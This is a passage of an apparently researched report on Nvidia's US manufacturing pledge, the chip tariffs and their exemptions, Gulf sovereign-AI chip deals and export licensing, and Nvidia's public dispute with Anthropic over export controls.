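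Trump has been fairly open about offering tariff relief in exchange for promises to build in the US. *For Trump, doubling down on tariffs is about power, not popularity* (2026) cites officials and others familiar with his thinking who say he sees tariffs partly as a way to force chief executives to build plants in the country. In August 2025 he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on chips but said that companies committed to building domestically would avoid it (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026, *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips*). He also said he would charge companies later if they promised to build and then didn't.

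### What the $500 billion counts

Nvidia's figure of $500 billion is the maximum value of goods its partners might produce. Ford and Ludlow (2025), in *Nvidia says it will build up to $500 billion of AI gear*, correctly reported it as output from manufacturing partnerships. Other outlets reported it as spending. TweakTown wrote in the headline of *NVIDIA to make American-made AI supercomputers in the US* that Nvidia "will spend half a trillion dollars".

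The servers a plant assembles are worth far more than the value the plant adds. Suppose a Texas plant assembles 1,000 server racks that sell for $3 million each, and adds $100,000 of value to each one. Its output is worth $3 billion, but only $100 million of that is added in Texas. If the $500 billion counts Nvidia's own sales, about $375 billion of it would be gross profit at the company's usual margin.

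The pledge has also become less ambitious as Nvidia has grown. $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year, which was more than Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue of about $115 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. By October 2026 Nvidia was taking in almost $115 billion every quarter, and $125 billion a year would now be less than a third of its data-centre sales.

Nvidia's announcement was headed "NVIDIA opens first US factories", but other companies do the manufacturing. TSMC makes the processors in Phoenix. Amkor and SPIL were to package and test them elsewhere in Arizona. Foxconn in Houston and Wistron near Dallas were to assemble the finished systems.

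Some of this was already under way. TSMC had chosen Phoenix in 2020, and Amkor had announced its Arizona plant in 2023. Reuters reported in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, that TSMC and Nvidia were discussing making Blackwell chips in Phoenix. Production there had started by the time of the pledge. The Texas assembly plants were newer. Invezz's *Nvidia unveils plans for US-made AI supercomputers amid $500B buildout* (2025) notes that many companies' manufacturing pledges from this period either predated Trump's presidency or followed their existing investment trends.

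### The pledge, the tariffs and the H20

Nvidia made its announcement during two weeks in which Washington was deciding several things that mattered to it.

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 April | Trump announces tariffs on most trading partners but exempts most chips |
| Early April | Huang attends the dinner at Mar-a-Lago |
| 9 April | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs an export licence |
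| 11 April | The administration extends the tariff exemption to servers, computers and smartphones |
| 13 April | Trump plays down the exemption and says that tariffs on electronics are still coming |
| 14 April | Nvidia announces its pledge; the government tells it that the H20 requirement will last indefinitely |
| 15 April | Trump promises Nvidia fast permits |

The public pledge can't have caused the exemption for servers, which came three days earlier, though Huang could have promised the investment privately before then. A single anonymous source in Michigan Public's report linked the supposed H20 reprieve to a promise by Nvidia to invest in American AI data centres, but the H20 restriction went ahead anyway. The exemption also covered phones and laptops, so Apple and the makers of personal computers had at least as much reason to ask for it.

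Judging by the dates, Nvidia may well have timed the announcement to protect the exemption. Trump had just said it wouldn't last, and he was again threatening tariffs on Taiwan's chips, according to a Guardian report relayed by RetailWire. Invezz described the move as defensive. Nvidia must have been planning the production itself for much longer.

The political benefit to Trump is much better documented. On the day Nvidia made the pledge, the White House's *TRUMP EFFECT* (2025) credited it to his policies. Grant, in *NVIDIA Comes Home with "Made in the USA" Supercomputer*, quotes Trump's promise that Nvidia's permits would be "expedited and quickly delivered". Trump offered the same to every company that committed to building in America, so the promise wasn't a special favour to Nvidia.

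### What the partners had built by late 2026

Nvidia had expected mass production in Texas to increase within 12 to 15 months, which meant by mid-July 2026. Wistron opened its $700 million plant in Fort Worth on 21 July, with Huang at the ceremony, and was already mass-producing the GB300 "superchip" there, a circuit board that carries several of Nvidia's processors (Wistron, 2026). *NVIDIA-Aktie im Minus* (Zoller, 2026) reports that Foxconn was still building its Houston plant that month.

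*NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that TSMC was producing some of the first American-made GPUs for the GB300 in Arizona by late July, but still had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) described the same packaging gap. A chip can't be used until it is packaged, so a GPU made in Phoenix crosses the Pacific twice before it reaches an American data centre.

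American plants probably won't close this gap before 2028. UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用* reports that Amkor plans to start production in Arizona early that year, and that TSMC aims to have its own advanced packaging there by 2029. TSMC has also signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. Nvidia's original announcement promised supercomputers made "entirely in the U.S.", and the four years end in April 2029. If the packaging plants open on schedule, the partners will have little more than a year before then to make complete systems in America.

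There seems to be no public count of how much of the $500 billion the partners have produced. If they had made little before July 2026, they would need to average about $180 billion a year to reach the full amount on time. That is about two-fifths of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its latest annual rate, so it is possible if a large share of the assembly moves to Texas. In December 2026 Nvidia repeated that it and its partners planned to produce "up to $500 billion", but this time it gave the figure without the four-year deadline.

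### Jobs

The jobs Nvidia cites are even harder to attribute to the company. In a press release of 1 December 2026, Nvidia said that it and its suppliers are "contributing to over 300,000 American manufacturing jobs". The number comes from a Stanford policy brief about data-centre investment across the whole country, and later in the release Nvidia said only that this investment "could support" that many jobs. Nvidia published the release at a conference in Washington on the day House members questioned Huang in private.

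The job numbers for individual factories are much smaller. Wistron's plant has created more than 500 jobs, at a cost of up to $1.4 million each. TSMC employs 3,500 people in Arizona, according to Newsday's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026), but those workers also make chips for Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. Amkor could employ more than 3,500 people once it finishes both phases of its site. The release also lists over 150,000 jobs supported by Micron's and Texas Instruments' investments, though neither company was one of the five partners in Nvidia's pledge.

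Construction adds many temporary jobs, more than 12,000 at TSMC's Phoenix site alone, and these jobs matter to the city and to the politicians who visit it. But modern chip and server plants are highly automated, so they need relatively few permanent workers even when the value of their output is very large.

### The chip tariffs and Nvidia's exemption

The Supreme Court struck down the April 2025 tariffs in February 2026. The chip tariff rests on a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. After a nine-month investigation, the Commerce Department found that the US fully manufactured only about 10 per cent of the chips it needed, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026).

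In January 2026 Trump imposed the 25 per cent tariff through which the government takes its share of H200 sales to China, but exempted chips for American data centres. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists six other exemptions, including those for research, start-ups and the public sector.

Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States almost tariff-free in the first half of 2026 under the data-centre exemption. A 25 per cent tariff on those units would have come to about $36 billion, roughly fifty times the cost of Wistron's factory. Not all of the units were Nvidia's, and its customers would have paid much of the tariff, but higher prices would probably have reduced its sales.

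The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that removing the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. Its members would pay more for their data centres, so the estimate may be too high.

This exemption depends on where a chip will be used, not where it was made, so a GPU made entirely in Taiwan qualifies as easily as one from Phoenix, even if the company selling it has pledged nothing. Trump's wish for a fast AI build-out explains the exemption better than Nvidia's factories do, particularly since AI investment has been supporting economic growth and share prices. New tariffs that the administration proposed in November 2026 on goods from 14 economies also largely spare chips and servers. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* describes Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom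 and Dell as "in the clear".

American production would matter more under the broader chip tariffs the administration has threatened. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) says the plan includes tariff relief tied to investment and production in the US. In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in America wouldn't pay the duties, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported the same remarks as a promise to companies that "commit" to American manufacturing. If a commitment is enough, a company could avoid billions of dollars in duties just by announcing plans. If the company has to produce, officials must decide whether Nvidia gets credit for factories owned by TSMC and Wistron.

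The administration's trade deal with Taiwan shows how such a rule might work. While a Taiwanese chipmaker is building an American plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. The benefit goes first to TSMC, which could pass some of it on to Nvidia through lower prices. The administration had not announced the broader tariffs by 26 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

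Nvidia also used American manufacturing to defend its sales to China of the H200, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Buchwald and Eadicicco report that when Trump imposed the January tariff, Nvidia praised him for letting the chip industry "compete to support high paying jobs and manufacturing in America".

### How the pledges of Apple, TSMC and AMD compare

| Company | Pledge | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
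| Nvidia | Up to $500 billion over four years | Value of systems that partners produce |
| Apple | $600 billion over four years | Apple's US spending, including suppliers, staff, data centres and television production |
| TSMC | $265 billion | Investment in its own American operations, mainly factories |
| AMD | No total when it announced Arizona production in April 2025 | – |

Apple benefited most clearly from its promise. In February 2025 it promised to spend $500 billion, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, raised the figure to $600 billion at the White House that August. At the same event, Trump threatened the 100 per cent chip tariff and said companies such as Apple would be exempt. Much of Apple's total is ordinary business spending, so it is as hard to check as Nvidia's.

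TSMC's pledge is easier to check because the company owns the buildings. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first factory was increasing production and contributing to profits. TSMC planned to start installing equipment in the second factory in late 2026 and in the third in September 2027. It added $100 billion to its pledge in July 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Trump to join TSMC groundbreaking amid $265 billion US chip pledge*.

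Trump visited TSMC's site on 4 December 2026 to celebrate the start of the fifth phase, and called it the largest industrial investment in American history. TSMC bought the land in 2020, during Trump's first term, and the Biden administration later awarded the company $6.6 billion, though Trump has credited his tariffs for new factories. Executives from TSMC's big customers spoke at the ceremony, but Huang, whom senators had questioned the day before, did not attend.

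AMD is the most useful comparison for judging what Nvidia's pledge achieved. It makes chips that compete directly with Nvidia's and also uses TSMC's factories, but it didn't promise hundreds of billions of dollars in April 2025. It still got similar treatment: the data-centre exemption, licences to sell weaker chips in China that August, and a place in the H200 rule for its MI325X. Nvidia's pledge may still have improved Huang's standing with Trump.

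### The investment in Intel

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of shares in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker. The US government had agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel four weeks earlier. Intel's share price rose by about 23 per cent on the day of Nvidia's announcement, which added roughly $2.5 billion to the value of the government's stake and helped make one of Trump's most unusual economic decisions look successful.

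Huang said that the administration wasn't involved in the deal, though he had told Lutnick about it and Lutnick was very excited. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to invest. The two companies agreed to develop chips that combine Intel's processors with Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia paid $23.28 a share for Intel stock that was trading at nearly $25. However, the agreement didn't commit Nvidia to making its chips in Intel's factories. Those factories needed large customers and were a main reason for the government's interest in Intel.

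Eleven weeks later, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. No public evidence connects the approval to the Intel investment, and Huang had been asking for access to China long before the investment. But the investment had little political or financial downside for Nvidia, and it gave Trump another reason to see the company as an ally.

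## Sovereign AI and the chip deals with Gulf states

Nvidia also gave Trump deals to announce abroad. In May 2025, a month after the factory pledge, Huang, then the company's chief executive, joined the president's trip to Saudi Arabia, where Nvidia promised hundreds of thousands of chips to a new state-backed company called Humain. Two days later, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a huge data-centre campus. Nvidia markets such projects as sovereign AI, its term for AI infrastructure that a country owns and runs itself. But neither country could get the chips without the US government's permission.

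### What Nvidia sells to governments

Huang told a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should turn its own data into AI rather than leave the work to others, because the data contains its language, history and culture. The argument is partly reasonable, since an American developer has little commercial reason to make a model excellent in a language with few speakers, and a ministry may not want to send health records abroad. But a country can meet many of these needs by adapting an open model on rented chips, which would earn Nvidia less than a national data centre.

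Governments and the companies they back mostly buy chips, networking equipment and software. Humain also uses Nvidia's open Nemotron models to train an Arabic chatbot, and plans to use Nvidia's simulation software for factories and smart cities, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*.

These customers make Nvidia less dependent on the giant cloud companies, which supplied $60.1 billion, or 56 per cent, of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

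Nvidia says less about how much it earns from sovereign AI. In August 2025 it expected more than $20 billion for the fiscal year to January 2026, roughly 9 per cent of its revenue. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that sovereign revenue more than tripled in the latest quarter, without giving an amount. If the earlier $20 billion was spread evenly over the year, tripling would mean at least $15 billion a quarter, about 13 per cent of revenue. This estimate is rough, and the total also depends on which customers Nvidia chooses to call sovereign.

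### From the announcements to the licences

Gulf countries had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, because the Biden administration feared that Chinese companies would get them there. In 2024 BIS offered trusted data centres an easier way to get the chips. The data centres had to disclose their customers and accept inspections by US officials, and BIS limited how many chips each could receive, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*.

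The UAE's main AI company, G42, was a particular worry because it had worked with Huawei. It agreed to use American technology instead as part of a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, removing the planned caps on both countries, but they still needed licences under the older rules. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

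Six months then passed before the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 or Humain. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the department had issued some licences for the UAE after the Emiratis produced plans for matching investments, but none covered G42.

On 19 November the US Commerce Department let each company buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's best chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington that week and raised his country's promised investment in America from $600 billion to $1 trillion, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). The new total is about equal to Saudi Arabia's annual GDP.

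If each GB300 counts as one processor, 35,000 of them have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, which is more than the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. But the approvals were small compared with the buyers' plans. Humain expected to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*.

The companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The department didn't publish the details of these requirements, so outsiders can't judge how rigorous they were.

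### What had arrived by late 2026

| | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Plans announced in May 2025 | 18,000 Blackwell chips at first, up to 500 megawatts over five years | A 5-gigawatt campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt cluster |
| Approved in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 |
| First chips reported | Late 2025 | By May 2026 |
| Next stage | 6,000 GPUs from late 2026, 21,000 more from mid-2027 | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |

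The Saudi orders are now much more specific than the original promise. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a further 84 megawatts of capacity with about 27,000 GPUs, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The 21,000 GPUs due in 2027 still depend on final agreements. Even if they all arrive, 84 megawatts would be less than 3 per cent of the 3 gigawatts Humain wants by 2030.

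In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building the first cluster, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. Khazna, G42's data-centre affiliate, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and was installing equipment, one of its executives told Khaleej Times (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). At the power use Humain expects per chip, 200 megawatts would power 60,000 to 86,000 GPUs, depending on the model.

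The first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026, but in late October it was unclear how far the work had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Official figures for the size of the first stage also differ. Officials cited in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put it at 500 megawatts. Capacity beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

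### Who controls a sovereign system

A country that owns a data centre gains some control. It can keep sensitive data at home, decide which local researchers get computing time, and continue using the chips it has if the US stops selling new ones. A customer who rents from an American cloud company has less protection against a price rise or a cancelled contract.

However, most of the Gulf capacity isn't for national use. Humain plans 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American client. Amwal reports that Amazon is due to run up to 150,000 GPUs in Riyadh, and Elon Musk's xAI plans a data centre of at least 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. American companies were also due to get four-fifths of the chips in the preliminary Emirati agreement. These projects give the Gulf states income and political influence, but they resemble renting out land and electricity more than the national self-sufficiency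 Huang described in Dubai.

The UAE wants to sell AI to other countries in turn. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the country was keen to help other nations with their sovereign AI (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Those nations would then depend on the UAE as well as the United States.

Buying from a second supplier helps only a little. AMD's systems were running at Humain by August 2026 (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026), which strengthens Humain's position in price negotiations with Nvidia. But AMD is American too, so its chips fall under the same export rules. Even after delivery, an owner may now need Washington's permission to rent installed chips to Chinese companies.

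The US government has loosened chip export rules most for G42. A BIS rule of July 2026 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026) lets G42 and its cloud division, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence. That permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it.

EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that export control experts had never seen such a condition and couldn't tell whether G42 could meet it by registering in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake. G42 is one of the best-known sovereign AI companies, but Emirati officials have indicated that it plans to become mostly American-owned, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

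### Nvidia's part in the deals

Nvidia supplied the chips and helped find customers for the data centres. Observer reports that on an earnings call in November 2025, Huang credited Nvidia's "deep partnership with Elon and xAI" for bringing xAI's project to Saudi Arabia. Nvidia can help create demand for its own chips by introducing an American AI developer to a government that has money and electricity.

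Huang also argued that the sales should be approved because a refused customer would turn to Huawei. G42's history made this more believable in the UAE than in most countries. But Huawei was already short of chips at home and would have struggled to supply anything close to 500,000 a year.

In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said his country was "all in on American tech" and not hedging, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). His statement suggests that American chips were by far the UAE's first choice, but it doesn't show what the country would have done after a refusal, because Washington had already approved the first chips.

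The administration turned a similar argument into a general policy. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data-centre services, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy and finance. One stated aim of the order is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

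The programme doesn't exempt anyone from export controls, and it offers as much to cloud companies and model developers as to Nvidia. Trump's advisers had their own reasons to favour it, so Huang was not solely responsible for it. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the Gulf approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a precedent for later deals.

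### The security objections

The oldest objection to the Gulf deals is that Chinese companies will get the computing power. Smuggling large numbers of chips out of a guarded data center campus would be hard, especially if American companies help run it, so the more serious risk is that Chinese companies will use the chips remotely.

The July rule partly addresses this. Shipments to G42 are exempt from licensing only if every end user is on the approved list, and the usual restrictions on Chinese-owned companies and military uses still apply, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

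But the rule weakens another safeguard. BIS normally attaches security and reporting conditions to a licence, and new shipments to G42 no longer need a licence. Any stricter duties would have to come from a separate agreement or from BIS's power to end the exemption. Core42 is one of the two companies that most need BIS to renew the exemption. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some criticism of the rule as inaccurate and argued that it would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

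Critics also object to building some of the world's largest AI clusters outside the United States. The full Abu Dhabi campus would draw about seventeen times as much power as Colossus did in March 2025. While chips are scarce, those sent to the Gulf aren't available to American data centres. A foreign government could also gain leverage over companies that rely on the chips there.

Supporters reply that electricity is now often scarcer than chips. New American data centres can wait years for a grid connection, while state-backed Emirati companies plan power stations and data centres together. A chip that would sit in a warehouse in Virginia might be useful sooner in Abu Dhabi. This argument works for projects that can't get power in the US, but it doesn't justify moving a cluster that could.

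The war between the US and Iran showed that Gulf data centres were vulnerable to military attack, a danger that had received less attention in the debate over Chinese access. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target the next month. By September the UAE was splitting the Stargate campus into several smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities, The National reports, citing Reuters. Spreading the chips out makes them harder to destroy, but it costs more and can slow the largest training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

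The Trump family's business with Emirati officials also makes it harder to trust that US officials judged chip applications on security alone. Four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. In the July 2026 rule, BIS promised to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the timing doesn't prove that the payments bought chips.

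### How buyers become lobbyists

Once a government has planned its economy around American chips, it has a strong reason to lobby for easier access to them. The Abu Dhabi campus alone is expected to cost more than $30 billion, and a licence delay could leave much of that investment idle. A government can also offer things that Nvidia can't, such as military bases and help in a war.

The UAE's Sheikh Tahnoon had been asking for chips since the Biden years, and after the Iran war began, Emirati officials asked the White House directly for a better export status. They pointed out that India had received one after becoming a major American defence partner, according to Hindustan Times. An Emirati delegation also met Vice President JD Vance, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of Congress in Washington, Zawya reports.

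In July BIS moved the UAE into a group that includes many of America's closest partners, though it kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to unapproved buyers. BIS cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its investments in the US. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, gained licence-free shipments to the UAE, so they too have a reason to defend the arrangement.

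Nvidia benefits from this pressure without paying for it, and its lobbying reports don't include any of it. But the July decision is weak evidence of Nvidia's own influence. The UAE had fought beside the United States and would have been a persuasive advocate even if Huang had never mentioned Huawei.

The tighter rules of November 2026 also restricted the UAE less than South-East Asia, because BIS made an exception for preapproved entities in the UAE, as Holland & Knight note. The difference partly reflects the suspected diversion through Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. It also fits the UAE's greater value to Washington as an ally and investor.

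## The public dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, was asking Washington for stricter controls on AI chips while Nvidia and its foreign customers were asking for easier access to them. The two companies have argued publicly since 2025 about whether chip controls work and how dangerous advanced AI is. Anthropic also uses Nvidia's chips, and in November 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

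### What Anthropic asked for in 2025

When DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models in January 2025, some people concluded that export controls had failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, disagreed, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important". In March Anthropic asked the Trump administration to close the "loophole" that let China buy the H20. It also wanted some countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that this position differed from Microsoft's and Nvidia's.

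Anthropic made its fullest case in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of 29 April 2025. It expected "powerful AI" as early as late 2026 and defined this as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It argued that the first country to build such systems would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", and that building them takes enormous computing power. Anthropic cited Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 American developers had increased the computing power used in training fivefold each year, while Chinese developers had increased it only threefold. At those rates the gap grows more than fourfold in three years.

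Anthropic also said that by 2027 countries limited to the chips the rules allowed could pay ten times as much to train a model. Its comment assumes that chips double in power every two years and that these countries stay at the level of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. Over seven years, this gives a factor of about 11, which roughly matches Anthropic's figure. The estimate leaves out any progress by Chinese chipmakers, which Huang emphasises.

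Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Diffusion Rule in force while revising it, because Chinese firms would use any pause to stockpile chips. They had already ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, before the April ban. Anthropic also asked the government to give BIS more money for enforcement and to lower the limit on orders that needed no licence from 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. But it was willing to let countries with secure data centres buy more chips if their governments signed agreements with Washington.

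### Nvidia's "tall tales" reply

Anthropic summarised its case the next day in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which said that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs with live lobsters. Nvidia responded that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way. It accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, 2025). Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company".

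Both smuggling incidents happened. In 2023 Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people with 70 high-end display cards and 280 kilograms of lobsters, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies*. The fake pregnancy concealed 202 processors, but a footnote in Anthropic's comment shows that they were Intel processors for ordinary computers, so the case is weak evidence about AI chip smuggling. Nvidia was also right that its data-centre equipment is heavy. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, which is too heavy to hide under clothing, but a van could carry it.

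Anthropic's larger examples vary in quality too. It cited a scheme that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company for $12 million, but that is about $226 per chip, far too cheap for AI accelerators. A case in Singapore was more relevant. By Anthropic's account, prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme to move servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. In its public reply, Nvidia ridiculed the lobster example but didn't address the Singapore case.

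The administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule two weeks after the exchange. In July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised much of the White House's AI strategy but still called strict export controls a crucial next step.

### Huang's attacks on Amodei's motives

In mid-2025 Huang moved from disputing Anthropic's evidence to questioning its motives. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang responded that Amodei thought AI was so scary, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it (Thubron, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China is like*). Amodei has denied holding that view, and Anthropic's requests to the government that year would not have restricted what its American competitors could build.

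Huang was equally critical of people who wanted to restrict China. In September 2025 he said on a podcast that "China hawk" should be a badge of shame and that such people's aims were "not patriotic", according to Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms*. Around the start of 2026 he said that no company should ask governments for more AI regulation, and called the intentions of those who did "deeply conflicted". He said that, as chief executives, they were obviously "advocating for themselves", though he was a chief executive too and was asking the government for permission to sell chips. Thubron thought Huang meant Amodei.

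### The campaign against "doomers"

In autumn 2025 Nvidia made a similar attack on a bill from Trump's own party. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana had proposed making chipmakers offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to Chinese ones. The New York Times reported that Nvidia portrayed such rules as left-wing paranoia spread by AI "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear AI could destroy humanity.

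The label comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charity help as many people as possible. Some of its members decided the best way to do this was to protect humanity from AI, and several of Anthropic's early investors were prominent supporters. Nvidia was probably trying to reach Republicans who had no firm view on chip exports but would distrust anything associated with Democratic donors and the Biden administration.

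Banks called his measure an "America First amendment" and told Steve Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, that he didn't know how anybody could oppose it, since nothing was more "America First" than keeping American chips from enemies. The campaign shocked other Republican supporters of the restrictions, according to the New York Times, and confused the debate by bringing in a Silicon Valley quarrel that many people in Washington had never heard of.

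"Doomer" was a poor description of the bill's sponsors. Banks was worried about what China would do with the chips, and a senator can worry about that without believing AI will take over. Nvidia had an argument against his reasoning, that a ban would strengthen Huawei, but by using the label it could avoid debating people whom voters and donors trusted on China.

### Amodei's case against selling chips to China

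Nvidia's planned investment did not change Anthropic's position. Two weeks after the announcement, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, said that Chinese developers were making up for their "deficit in compute" by training small models to copy larger American ones.

Amodei went much further at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, a week after BIS issued the rule allowing H200 sales. He called the policy "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He argued that the H200 wasn't Nvidia's best chip but was better than anything China could otherwise get. Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* reports that he asked his audience to imagine tens of millions of people smarter than any Nobel laureate, all controlled by one country.

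In a statement on the new rule, Nvidia had already accused the administration's critics of "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says US 'Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea'*. Each company was accusing the other side of helping China.

The week after Davos, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found it more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. One remedy was to stop selling chips to China. Amodei dismissed the idea, which Lutnick had voiced, of getting the Chinese "addicted" to American chips. He wrote that China would build its own chip industry whatever the US did, and that this would take many years. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that selling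 chips in the meantime would just give China "a big boost".

Amodei thus assumes that American sales have little effect on how fast Huawei grows, while Huang assumes they have a large effect. Beijing later restricted the H200, so the sales boosted China much less than Amodei had feared.

### The 2026 argument over slowing down

In June 2026 Amodei cited the models' progress as evidence, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years they had gone from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, common industry standards and international cooperation, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người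 nghe cuộc gọi*. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support.

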